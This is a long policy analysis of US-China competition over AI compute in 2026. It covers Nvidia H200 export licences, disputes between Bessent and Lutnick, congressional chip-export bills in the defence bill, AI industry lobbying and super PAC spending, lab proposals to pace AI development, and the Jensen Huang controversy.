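Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department, which issues export licences, wrote this into its rules. It switched from presumptively refusing such sales to reviewing them case by case. It also required independent testing of the chips in the United States and capped Chinese purchases at half the volume that American customers had bought of the same product.

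That last condition is a kind of compute ratio, 2 to 1 in America's favour, but Washington imposed it on its own exporters without negotiating it with anyone. It also applied to each product separately. American companies were by then buying mostly Blackwell chips, which remained off limits to China, so America's overall lead could stay much larger than 2 to 1.

Few sales followed. In November 2026 Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he said was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He attributed the low demand to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right, the licences have barely changed the compute ratio, and Chinese buyers rather than American officials kept the lead wide. Beijing seems willing to accept less compute now to depend less on American suppliers later. A negotiator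 could then expect little in return for access to H200s. Blackwell chips might tempt Beijing more, since Chinese factories cannot match them.

Even the ceiling on sales is somewhat unclear. On 13 November Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s", according to *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026). A week later he named the H200 as the limit. He may have been treating the two chips as one class, since they differ mainly in memory, or he may have misspoken. An inconsistency like this in an arms agreement could cause a serious dispute.

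The administration's two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Bessent called the H200 Nvidia's "second tier" chip, and officials who define the lead as having the best technology can sell the second best without feeling they have given anything up. Sales also serve the goal of commercial dominance, and the government earns money from each one.

China's leverage in trade is another reason for the administration's flexibility. In September the administration was still complaining that China's deliveries of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics, were falling short, and it obtained only a two-month extension of the trade truce. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that the extension postponed the question of technology restrictions to the next round of talks. Export controls are thus part of a wider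 bargain over tariffs, soybeans and minerals. By treating them this way, Trump has implicitly accepted that the size of the American lead is negotiable.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A count of compute by location would credit those rented chips to another country, even though China has the use of them. By the end of the week, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Neither the new curbs nor the earlier licences stopped the summits, which suggests that Beijing will discuss AI risk with Washington without first winning concessions on chips.

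### Divisions inside the administration

The November curbs followed a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and has been accused of illegally sending them on to China, which it denies. Bessent said that his own department, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months. He blamed the delay on the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. The quarrel became public as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was losing his job in a scandal over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

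Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, describe a sharper confrontation. Their sources say that Bessent challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November, that Rubio had earlier drafted a memo on the problem, and that Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts because he feared escalating the trade war. The Commerce Department denies the confrontation happened. The sources are anonymous and clearly side with Bessent, so their account of Lutnick's motives deserves some caution. But Bessent himself described the policy disagreement on television. Curi and Caputo also found from public records that Commerce had added no company to its main blacklist, the Entity List, in more than a year.

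Within the administration, the officials who want to talk to Beijing about safety are different from those who would let it have more chips. Bessent negotiated the incident channel and also wants stricter chip enforcement. Lutnick reportedly resisted enforcement for the sake of trade, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he did so out of concern about AI risk. Neither group has asked for a limit on American compute.

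Trump could narrow the lead, or agree with China about AI, in three different ways:

| Act | What this administration has done | Known support inside it | Known resistance inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk about risks | Created the Dialogue and incident channel; reached the understanding on military AI | Trump and Bessent | Kratsios, if talks lead towards global governance |
| Allow a smaller lead through trade | Licensed H200 sales; was slow to act against suspected diversion | Trump, up to the H200; reportedly Lutnick, on enforcement | Bessent, Rubio and the security agencies, on enforcement |
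| Sign a limit on US compute | Nothing | None in public | Trump opposes slowing down; Kratsios opposes outside control |

Talks have the strongest precedent, and they have the fewest opponents because no one has to give anything up. They could still make further steps easier. Officials who had spent a year comparing tests of dangerous models would know better what a limit should cover, and a working incident channel would give each side some evidence of whether the other reports honestly. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that it is very difficult for the two governments to take aggressive action together because both see AI as a source of competitive advantage, and events in 2026 have so far supported her view.

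The H200 licences are a weaker precedent for a compute agreement than they appear. Selling China one unit of compute would halve a lead of 9 to 1, while American companies would keep all their compute and Nvidia would make money. Halving the lead by cutting American compute would mean removing half of that compute. Trump could also stop issuing licences the next day, whereas an agreement would bind him for years. His willingness to sell chips shows that he will tolerate some reduction in the lead, but it is little evidence of whether he would make American companies stop building.

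Whether the administration would sign a limit may depend largely on Trump himself. Asked about his differences with Lutnick, Bessent said that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". If Trump wanted a limit, his advisers' past statements would probably not stop him, and he could say that the Dialogue had given him reason to change his mind. He has an opportunity to pursue one in Miami, since he and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The publicly known issues for the Miami meeting, however, are tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

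## Congress between chip restrictions and calls for an agreement

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump received Xi in Washington, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer held a news conference with Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim to call for votes on bills that would keep advanced American AI technology out of China. The same day, seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to negotiate an agreement with Xi on how both countries develop frontier AI. The two demands are compatible, because denying China chips and limiting what American companies build are separate policies. But only the chip restrictions have many Republican supporters and are in a bill that Congress is likely to pass.

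### Three bills on chips

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in which chips the Commerce Department lets companies sell to China. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the House version, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026), the bill sets different rules for chips depending on their power. For chips like the H200, Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress could pass a joint resolution in that time to block the sale. For more powerful chips, including the best Blackwells, Commerce would have to refuse every application. It would also have to refuse licences for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceeded a much lower threshold. This would prevent Nvidia from selling China a new chip designed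 to fall just under the main limit, as it did with the H20 under earlier rules.

In April, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a Senate version with Warren. Their co-sponsors were the Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and the Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would have cancelled existing licences for China and frozen new ones until the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Commerce would have had to wait 30 days before issuing a licence, but the Senate version had no special procedure for blocking one.

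Cotton's Chip Security Act targets smuggling. It would require location tracking for advanced chips and require exporters to report any that were diverted or tampered with, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version in March by 42 votes to 0. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, later offered his own text as an amendment to the House defence bill. That text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would first require an assessment of which tracking mechanisms work reliably.

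The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would give American allies 150 days to tighten their own controls on the machines that make chips. If they did not, Manufacturing Dive reports, Commerce would extend American controls to foreign-made equipment that uses US software, technology or components. The main target is the Dutch company ASML, and the Dutch government has objected. Ricketts and Kim led the bill in the Senate, joined by Schumer and the Republican Jim Risch. By June it had five sponsors from each party, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 4281*. The Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) lists five Republicans and five Democrats as original co-sponsors of his House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced this bill too.

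### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The sponsors' best chance of turning these bills into law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill to which Congress attaches other measures. The same plan failed for Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate passed it in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final NDAA after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

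In July 2026 senators put all three new bills into the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes to the Senate's NDAA. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, took this as a sign of broad support among senior senators. The NDAA then stalled. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed, and on 22 July the House passed its own version by only 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). These close votes are poor evidence of Congress's views on chips, because Senate Democrats were objecting to the war with Iran and the bill's cost, and the House had attached a contentious measure on voter eligibility.

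The chip bills advanced again after the midterm elections. In November many Republicans joined Democrats in promising tighter controls as anger at Nvidia grew, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the defence package. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which partly relays Bloomberg's reporting.

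Negotiators had softened the bills by then. The ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China; an earlier version would have banned this work. Congress had still not passed the bills by 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was urging the Senate to act. The three bills are close to becoming law, but none has reached Trump for his signature.

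Trump could veto the NDAA, though Banks has made a veto awkward by presenting the AI Overwatch Act as Trump's own policy written into law. But David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the House version an assault on presidential authority.

### What a president could still do

Together, the bills would close or narrow most of the ways in which a president could let China catch up in compute:

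| Way to narrow the lead | What the bills would do |
|---|---|
| Sell Blackwell-class chips to China | AI Overwatch Act: ban it for at least 18 months |
| Sell H200-class chips | AI Overwatch Act: require certifications and give Congress 30 days to object |
| Let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad | AI Overwatch Act: restrict remote access |
| Enforce the rules on smuggling loosely | Chip Security Act: make diverted chips easier to trace |
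| Let China buy more chipmaking machines | MATCH Act: restrict sales and servicing, including by allied companies |
| Limit American compute | Nothing |

The ban on Blackwells would cover the chips that Beijing probably wants most, so a president who promised them as part of an agreement would first have to persuade Congress to change the law. But if the 18 months begin when Trump signs the NDAA this December, the ban would expire around June 2028, seven months before his term ends. He could negotiate before then and deliver the chips afterwards, unless Congress renewed the ban.

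The 30-day review is a weaker restraint. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s, and Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against such sales, none of which stopped a sale. The president can veto a resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. A president could therefore keep allowing H200 sales with the support of 34 senators, whereas a treaty that reduced the lead by the same amount would need 67.

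One clause in the original Senate text came close to writing the compute ratio into law. Before approving a sale, Commerce would have had to certify that it would not harm America's advantage over China in "total nationally installed processing power capacity". But officials could have argued about the baseline. Suppose American compute grows from 9 units to 23 in a year, as on the recent trend, while China starts with 1 unit and adds 0.2 of its own. If Nvidia also sold China one unit, the ratio would be about 10 to 1, above today's 9 to 1, so Commerce could say the lead had survived. Without the sale, the ratio would be 19 to 1, so Banks could say the sale had nearly halved the lead.

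The clause may not have survived the negotiations. *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a press release from Banks's office carried by the local news site WBIW, summarises the NDAA version. It lists certifications on American chip supply, end users and remote access, but none on the compute lead. Even the original clause applied only to export licences, so it would not have stopped a president from promising to build less compute at home.

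The Chip Security Act could even help a president who wanted an agreement. Inspectors enforcing a compute ceiling would need to know where chips are, and a working system for tracking exported chips would provide some of the technology and experience they need. It would not be enough, because China would be very unlikely to let an American system track Huawei's chips, and the act does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

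### Schumer's charge

At his news conference, Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls" and accused him of handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow overseas. He said Trump had put in place the most rigorous export controls in modern history.

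Both men exaggerated. Trump did bargain over chip controls in trade talks, which Khawam calls a marked departure from the long-standing American position. But few of the chips reached China. Nvidia told investors that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and by December it had stopped selling them there. Desai was right that Biden also let Nvidia sell certain chips to China, but Trump has since loosened some of Biden's controls.

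The charge matters more as a warning to future negotiators. Schumer attacked bargaining over chips itself, and Warren said at the same event that Congress should set export policy by law rather than leave it to talks with China. Republicans would make the same accusation against a Democratic president who offered Beijing chips in return for limits on AI, and they could quote Schumer to support it.

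### The calls for an agreement

The seventeen senators wanted Trump to raise AI with Xi. They asked for talks on standards for developing and testing models, on monitoring, on human control of autonomous systems and on "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was one of the signers.

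The senators' request went much further than the dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi announced the next day. A verified agreement on how companies develop AI would need inspections, and a pause would hold back American labs. Yet the senators justified their request partly as a way of "protecting American safety and leadership in AI". They asked for rules on how both countries build AI, and did not suggest that the two should have equal compute.

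Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, has gone further by calling for a treaty and proposing a bill to ban superintelligence, usually understood as AI far more capable than people. Even a strict ban would not have to require compute parity, since each country could keep its chips for permitted uses. But the country with more compute could build superintelligence sooner if it broke the ban, so Chinese negotiators would have reason to ask for limits on American chips too.

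John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act. An emergency stop is a domestic safeguard and would not change the ratio of U.S. to Chinese compute. A Republican can support it more easily than a treaty because it doesn't require trusting China.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, has argued against a moratorium on AI. The usual objection to a moratorium is that China would keep building while the United States stood still. That objection is strong against a unilateral pause but weaker against a mutual one, which the United States could end as soon as it caught China cheating. The disagreement is then mostly about whether inspectors would catch the cheating in time. Johnson's opposition would matter most if a president chose a form of agreement that needed a vote in the House as well as the Senate.

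### Senators who might support both

Six Democratic senators have sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act or both: Schumer, Warren, Kim, Shaheen, Cortez Masto and Chris Coons. At least eleven of the September letter's seventeen signatories, including Cantwell, sponsored neither bill. Most of the signatories would probably still vote for the chip bills, since Roll Call described Senate Democrats in general as pressing for votes on them that week.

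Republican senators Banks, Cotton, Ricketts, Risch and Mike Crapo have each sponsored at least one of the two bills, but none of them signed the letter. Every signatory was a Democrat, so the senators who want both chip restrictions and an agreement with China are, as far as their public commitments show, all Democrats.

It is unclear what compute ratio those senators could accept. A pause on new models would not by itself limit chips. If export controls stayed in place, the American lead could keep growing, reaching 19 to 1 within a year on the figures above. With both countries capped at 9 units, the ratio after five years would be 4.5 to 1 if China kept adding 0.2 units a year, or 1.25 to 1 if its annual output started at 0.2 units and doubled every year.

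The MATCH Act is meant to keep China near the slower of those paths. A senator could therefore vote for all three chip bills and later for equal ceilings without contradiction, expecting actual parity to be a long way off. Xi's negotiators can work this out too. The Chinese government has already said that measures like these would severely disrupt trade and the semiconductor industry, and it would see little value in a ceiling that American law was preventing it from reaching. China may therefore refuse the terms that suit these senators best.

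### How hawkish is Congress?

People who describe Congress as united against China usually have votes like the 42 to 0 in mind, and the description is fair when it comes to denying China chips. Two House committee votes drew only two noes in total, senators from both parties sponsored the bills in almost equal numbers, and Banks called the December hearing with Nvidia's chief executive the most bipartisan he had ever been part of. But Congress has given in to pressure before, when it dropped the GAIN AI Act, and negotiators have weakened the current bills.

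These votes are much weaker evidence of whether Congress wants American AI development to go on without limits. Keeping Blackwells out of China does almost no harm to American voters, and some American companies gain from it because they compete with Chinese labs or want the chips themselves. Capping American compute would cost companies and their investors a great deal. A member of Congress can cast the same vote for the chip ban because it preserves the American lead or because slowing China makes it safer for the United States to slow down too.

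A 2025 Senate vote is some direct evidence against a consensus for unlimited development. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Some of them were defending states' rights more than regulation, but almost none were willing to leave AI that free of rules. Sanders, Kennedy and the seventeen signatories have since asked for very different restraints.

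Still, not all of these people are potential votes for parity. Warren, Shaheen and Cortez Masto backed a bill that orders the administration to write a strategy for winning the AI race, and Schumer attacked Trump for helping China win it. Banks says the winner "will determine the future of global military superiority". If senators believe that, they may accept safety rules that bind both countries, because the United States can follow the rules and stay ahead. They would find a low ceiling on American compute much harder to accept, and neither chamber has yet had to vote on one.

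## How the AI industry divides

A ceiling on American compute would cost American technology companies a great deal, and they would lobby senators before any vote on one. So far they have mostly lobbied over whether Nvidia may sell chips to China. Their positions on those sales are a poor guide to how they would react to a ceiling, because Nvidia, which has the most to gain from Chinese customers, also has the most to lose if American customers stop buying.

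### What each group could gain or lose

The table compares three policies for five groups. The entries are based on how each group makes its money, so a company's stated policy may differ.

| Group | More chip sales to China | Equal ceilings | Limits on research compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Gain customers | Lose most American growth; recover part of it if China may buy up to its limit | Lose some orders from labs |
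| Cloud companies | Lose chips they could have bought themselves | Lose the use of planned data centres; can charge more for existing ones | Lose some research customers |
| Frontier labs | Face stronger Chinese rivals | Cannot serve many more customers | Develop models more slowly, as do their rivals; save money |
| Equipment makers | Lose some orders if China builds fewer chip factories | Lose orders from factories supplying America; gain Chinese ones if export controls allow | Little change |
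| Investors | Gain through Nvidia; may lose through the labs | Lose heavily across the industry | Lose some growth; labs may become profitable sooner |

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, more than double the figure a year earlier. H200 sales in China had recently made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, and 1% of that quarter's total is about $1.1 billion. If American buyers accounted for 78% of the total, which is the US share of the world's new compute, they spent about $84 billion. A compute ceiling that cut their orders by 2% would then cost Nvidia about $1.7 billion, more than the H200 sales in China brought in.

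Nvidia would do better if an agreement let China buy American chips up to its own limit, but those sales probably wouldn't make up for the ones it lost in the United States. Under equal ceilings of 9 units, China could add 8 units once. On the recent trend, the United States would add 14 units in the first year and 38 in the second, and the ceiling would rule out all of them. Nvidia may therefore want to sell China as many chips as Washington allows and still oppose any cap on what Americans can buy, so its interest in Chinese customers would not necessarily make it an ally for a president seeking parity.

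Cloud companies have already committed huge sums to buildings and power. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the International Energy Agency found that five major technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and expected the figure to rise another 75% in 2026, to at least $700 billion. If a company is not allowed to install chips in a new data centre, it has paid for a building and an expensive electricity connection that it cannot use for computing.

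Washington could soften the largest chip owners' opposition to a ceiling by giving each company a quota in proportion to the chips it already had. With supply fixed and demand growing, those owners could raise their prices. Newer companies and customers would object. Cloud companies would also have reason to press for a ceiling that counts chips by location, because chips they installed in the Gulf states would then not count toward the U.S. total.

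Frontier labs are the group most likely to accept limits on research compute. Research is a major cost for them, and a lab that spends less on it loses little if its rivals must do the same. The leading lab would benefit most, because its rivals would find it harder to catch up. Equal ceilings on all compute would hurt every lab, because they would also limit how many customers each could serve.

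Equipment makers are in an unusual position because chips and chipmaking machines are partly substitutes. When Washington blocks chip sales to China, China has more reason to buy machines and make its own. Equal ceilings of 9 would leave China with 8 units to buy or produce, and if it chose to produce them, companies such as ASML could sell to its factories for years. The MATCH Act would prevent many of those sales, so equipment makers have more reason to fight that bill than to fight a ceiling that came with looser export controls.

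Investors who own shares across the industry cannot escape a compute ceiling by moving money from one AI company to another. ABC News reports that Nvidia alone lost more than $2 trillion in market value between its peak in October 2026 and early December. Neither the United States nor China had proposed a limit on compute by then. Many Americans own shares in these companies through retirement funds, so senators would hear about falling prices from voters as well as from Wall Street.

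### Lobbying and the midterm elections

On 3 September 2026, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) urged congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. ITI's members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. Roll Call quotes the groups' warning that the act would reinforce a "perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". They said even the impression of deepening government control over American technology was harmful. They also opposed the MATCH Act. Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's campaign against the chip bills, according to Axios, as cited by Roll Call.

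The groups' objection would apply more strongly to a compute agreement, because inspectors would have to count chips inside American data centres and report the total to Beijing.

AI companies' spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly. The government watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold 2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according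 to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

Whether Nvidia or Anthropic spends more on lobbying depends on which payments are counted. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, found that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter. But CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* attributes a much larger campaign, totaling $10.5 million, to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, compared that total with the disclosures. Nvidia's own team had reported $4.97 million for 2025, and the filings did not explain $3.7 million of CBS's total. Access to officials may matter more than spending, since CBS's sources said Teter spoke several times a day with officials,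 including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The companies and their backers have also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One of the two main networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which gave $40 million to one of its committees, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations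 in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

Neither network got much for its money. In a Democratic House primary in New York, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost despite $4.8 million of support by Stan's count. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Public First opposed a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat, but a candidate it had supported in an Alabama primary lost the general election. In October Sam Altman said that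 AI money in politics was clearly not working.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress in the same elections. A senator thinking of voting for a compute agreement has less reason to fear the industry's campaign money than before the midterms. But in the midterms the companies were fighting over regulation, which threatens them far less than a compute ceiling would. The five technology companies are forecast to invest about as much every hour in 2026 as the super PACs' $79 million, and they could easily spend ten times that amount against a treaty.

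The donations also show that opinions on AI safety and on China do not divide along the same lines. White records that Public First, a network that wants American AI companies to accept stronger safeguards, spent $263,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts in his primary. Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican who leads the MATCH Act, is mainly concerned with keeping chipmaking machines out of China.

### Two arguments for American leadership

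Nvidia and Anthropic both say that their policies preserve American leadership, but by leadership Nvidia means market share, while Anthropic means a wide lead over China in AI capability.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that older generations of American chips should be free to compete abroad wherever the government permits their sale (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The reasoning, which resembles the White House's case for commercial dominance, is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write software for them and give Huawei less money to improve its own chips, while Americans keep the newest ones.

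The H200 licences were a good test of this argument, and the results do not support it. Nvidia's sales under them were too small to keep China dependent on American technology or to pay for much American research. Huang could fairly answer that the licences came too late, because Chinese companies had learned from years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. If so, the argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, and Washington would have to offer Blackwells to revive it.

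When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI development to slow down, he also demanded stronger controls on chip exports and action against Chinese labs that allegedly train on American models' outputs (distillation). Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, took these demands as evidence that he mainly wanted to protect the American lead. Amodei argues that the slowdown and the restrictions support each other, because American labs can slow down safely only if Chinese labs cannot overtake them.

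Parrack estimates how far the compute lead would let American labs slow down. If a leading American lab does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart, it could slow to about 53% of its present pace before the Chinese lab began to gain on it. If chip sales doubled the Chinese lab's compute, the American lab would be about 1.3 times as fast and could slow only to about 75%. Export controls therefore help American labs that want to slow down on their own.

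But this works only if Chinese progress depends on Chinese chips, and the small gap in model quality suggests that other things matter too. Distillation can let a lab progress faster than its own hardware would allow, so Amodei also wants action against it, though nobody knows how well that would work.

Anthropic's policy also makes an agreement harder to reach. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Qi that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Beijing will be reluctant to limit its AI while Washington tightens controls designed to keep China behind. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down.

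Each company's argument also suits its business. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese labs. Speaking about Anthropic's support for regulation, James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from rules that hinder its competitors. These interests are a reason to check both companies' claims against evidence such as the H200 orders, but they do not make either company wrong.

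Neither Nvidia's argument nor Anthropic's is compatible with equal compute. Nvidia's allows the US lead to narrow, as long as Nvidia supplies the chips that narrow it. Anthropic's requires the lead to stay wide, at least until China accepts limits of its own.

### The calls to slow down

Soon after Amodei proposed slowing down, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) explain that AI was speeding up its own development while safety measures kept failing. Leicht thinks most developers would rather catch up on safety before accelerating further. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for the tools needed to deliberately pace the automation of AI research.

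The companies had not agreed on what they would limit. Leicht lists three possibilities: the capabilities of models, the allocation of computing power, and the division of a company's resources between running current models and developing new ones. The third is close to a limit on research compute. American companies would accept it much more easily than a ceiling on total compute, because they could keep every chip and sell as much AI as they liked. Amodei suggested that independent evaluators work inside the labs, with access to models, logs and internal communications. If American labs became used to this, a future treaty on research compute could rely on a tested method of inspection, though admitting Chinese inspectors would be a much larger step.

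Labs would also need the government's help. An agreement among competitors to slow down might break antitrust law, and some people think the president could use that law to stop the labs from making one. Leicht says that not all of the frontier industry supports pacing, and a single major defector would leave the risk almost as high. Government rules could solve both problems, but Trump has shown no interest in them and Congress seems unlikely to act in time.

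OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic published its own perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

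Brockman was proposing limits on AI less than a month after an election in which he had been a leading donor to a campaign for light regulation. A company could hold both positions, since it might prefer one strict national or international rule to many state laws. But senators will want to know which position OpenAI would spend money to support.

None of these proposals, as reported, allows for a smaller American lead in compute, but the United States could still lose its lead in model quality under them. If American labs were eight months ahead and waited at a capability limit for a year while they improved their safeguards, Chinese labs would reach that limit four months before the Americans moved past it. The United States would keep its lead in compute, which Amodei's export controls are meant to protect. The labs are evidently more willing to risk a temporary tie in models than to give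 up chips, so a president could more easily win their support for limits on research than for equal compute ceilings.

### The Nvidia controversy

The argument over chip sales became a scandal in November 2026. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect that Alice Huang, a former executive of the chip buyer Megaspeed, has ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang had an affair with her that he did not volunteer to Nvidia's board. No public evidence has proved the suspected ties or shown that the relationship affected any sale. Jensen Huang maintains that Nvidia complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. He resigned and returned as chief executive 11 days later, according to *6 Questions About Jensen Huang's Stunning Return as Nvidia CEO* (Chow, 2026). Trump telephoned him twice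 during his absence, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

The government tightened its export rules while he was gone. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the new rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau is part of the Commerce Department, so Lutnick's department was publicly crediting its own rule to the officials who had accused it of delay.

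According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts sales there to qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States, subject to reporting. American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia while local competitors wait for licences. The exemption may help explain why tighter export controls need not unite the whole industry against them, whereas a ceiling on American compute probably would.

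The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The pressure on Nvidia continued. A CBS News investigation, *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners.

Huang testified on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had not knowingly sold to anyone who diverted them. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called his support for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable". Ricketts told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

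The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the clearest sign of a changed position when he decided, on the day of the hearing, to let the chip bills into the defence package. The scandal probably hastened his decision. Ricketts, Warren and Andy Kim had all sponsored chip bills long before November, so their attacks on Huang did not show a change of mind.

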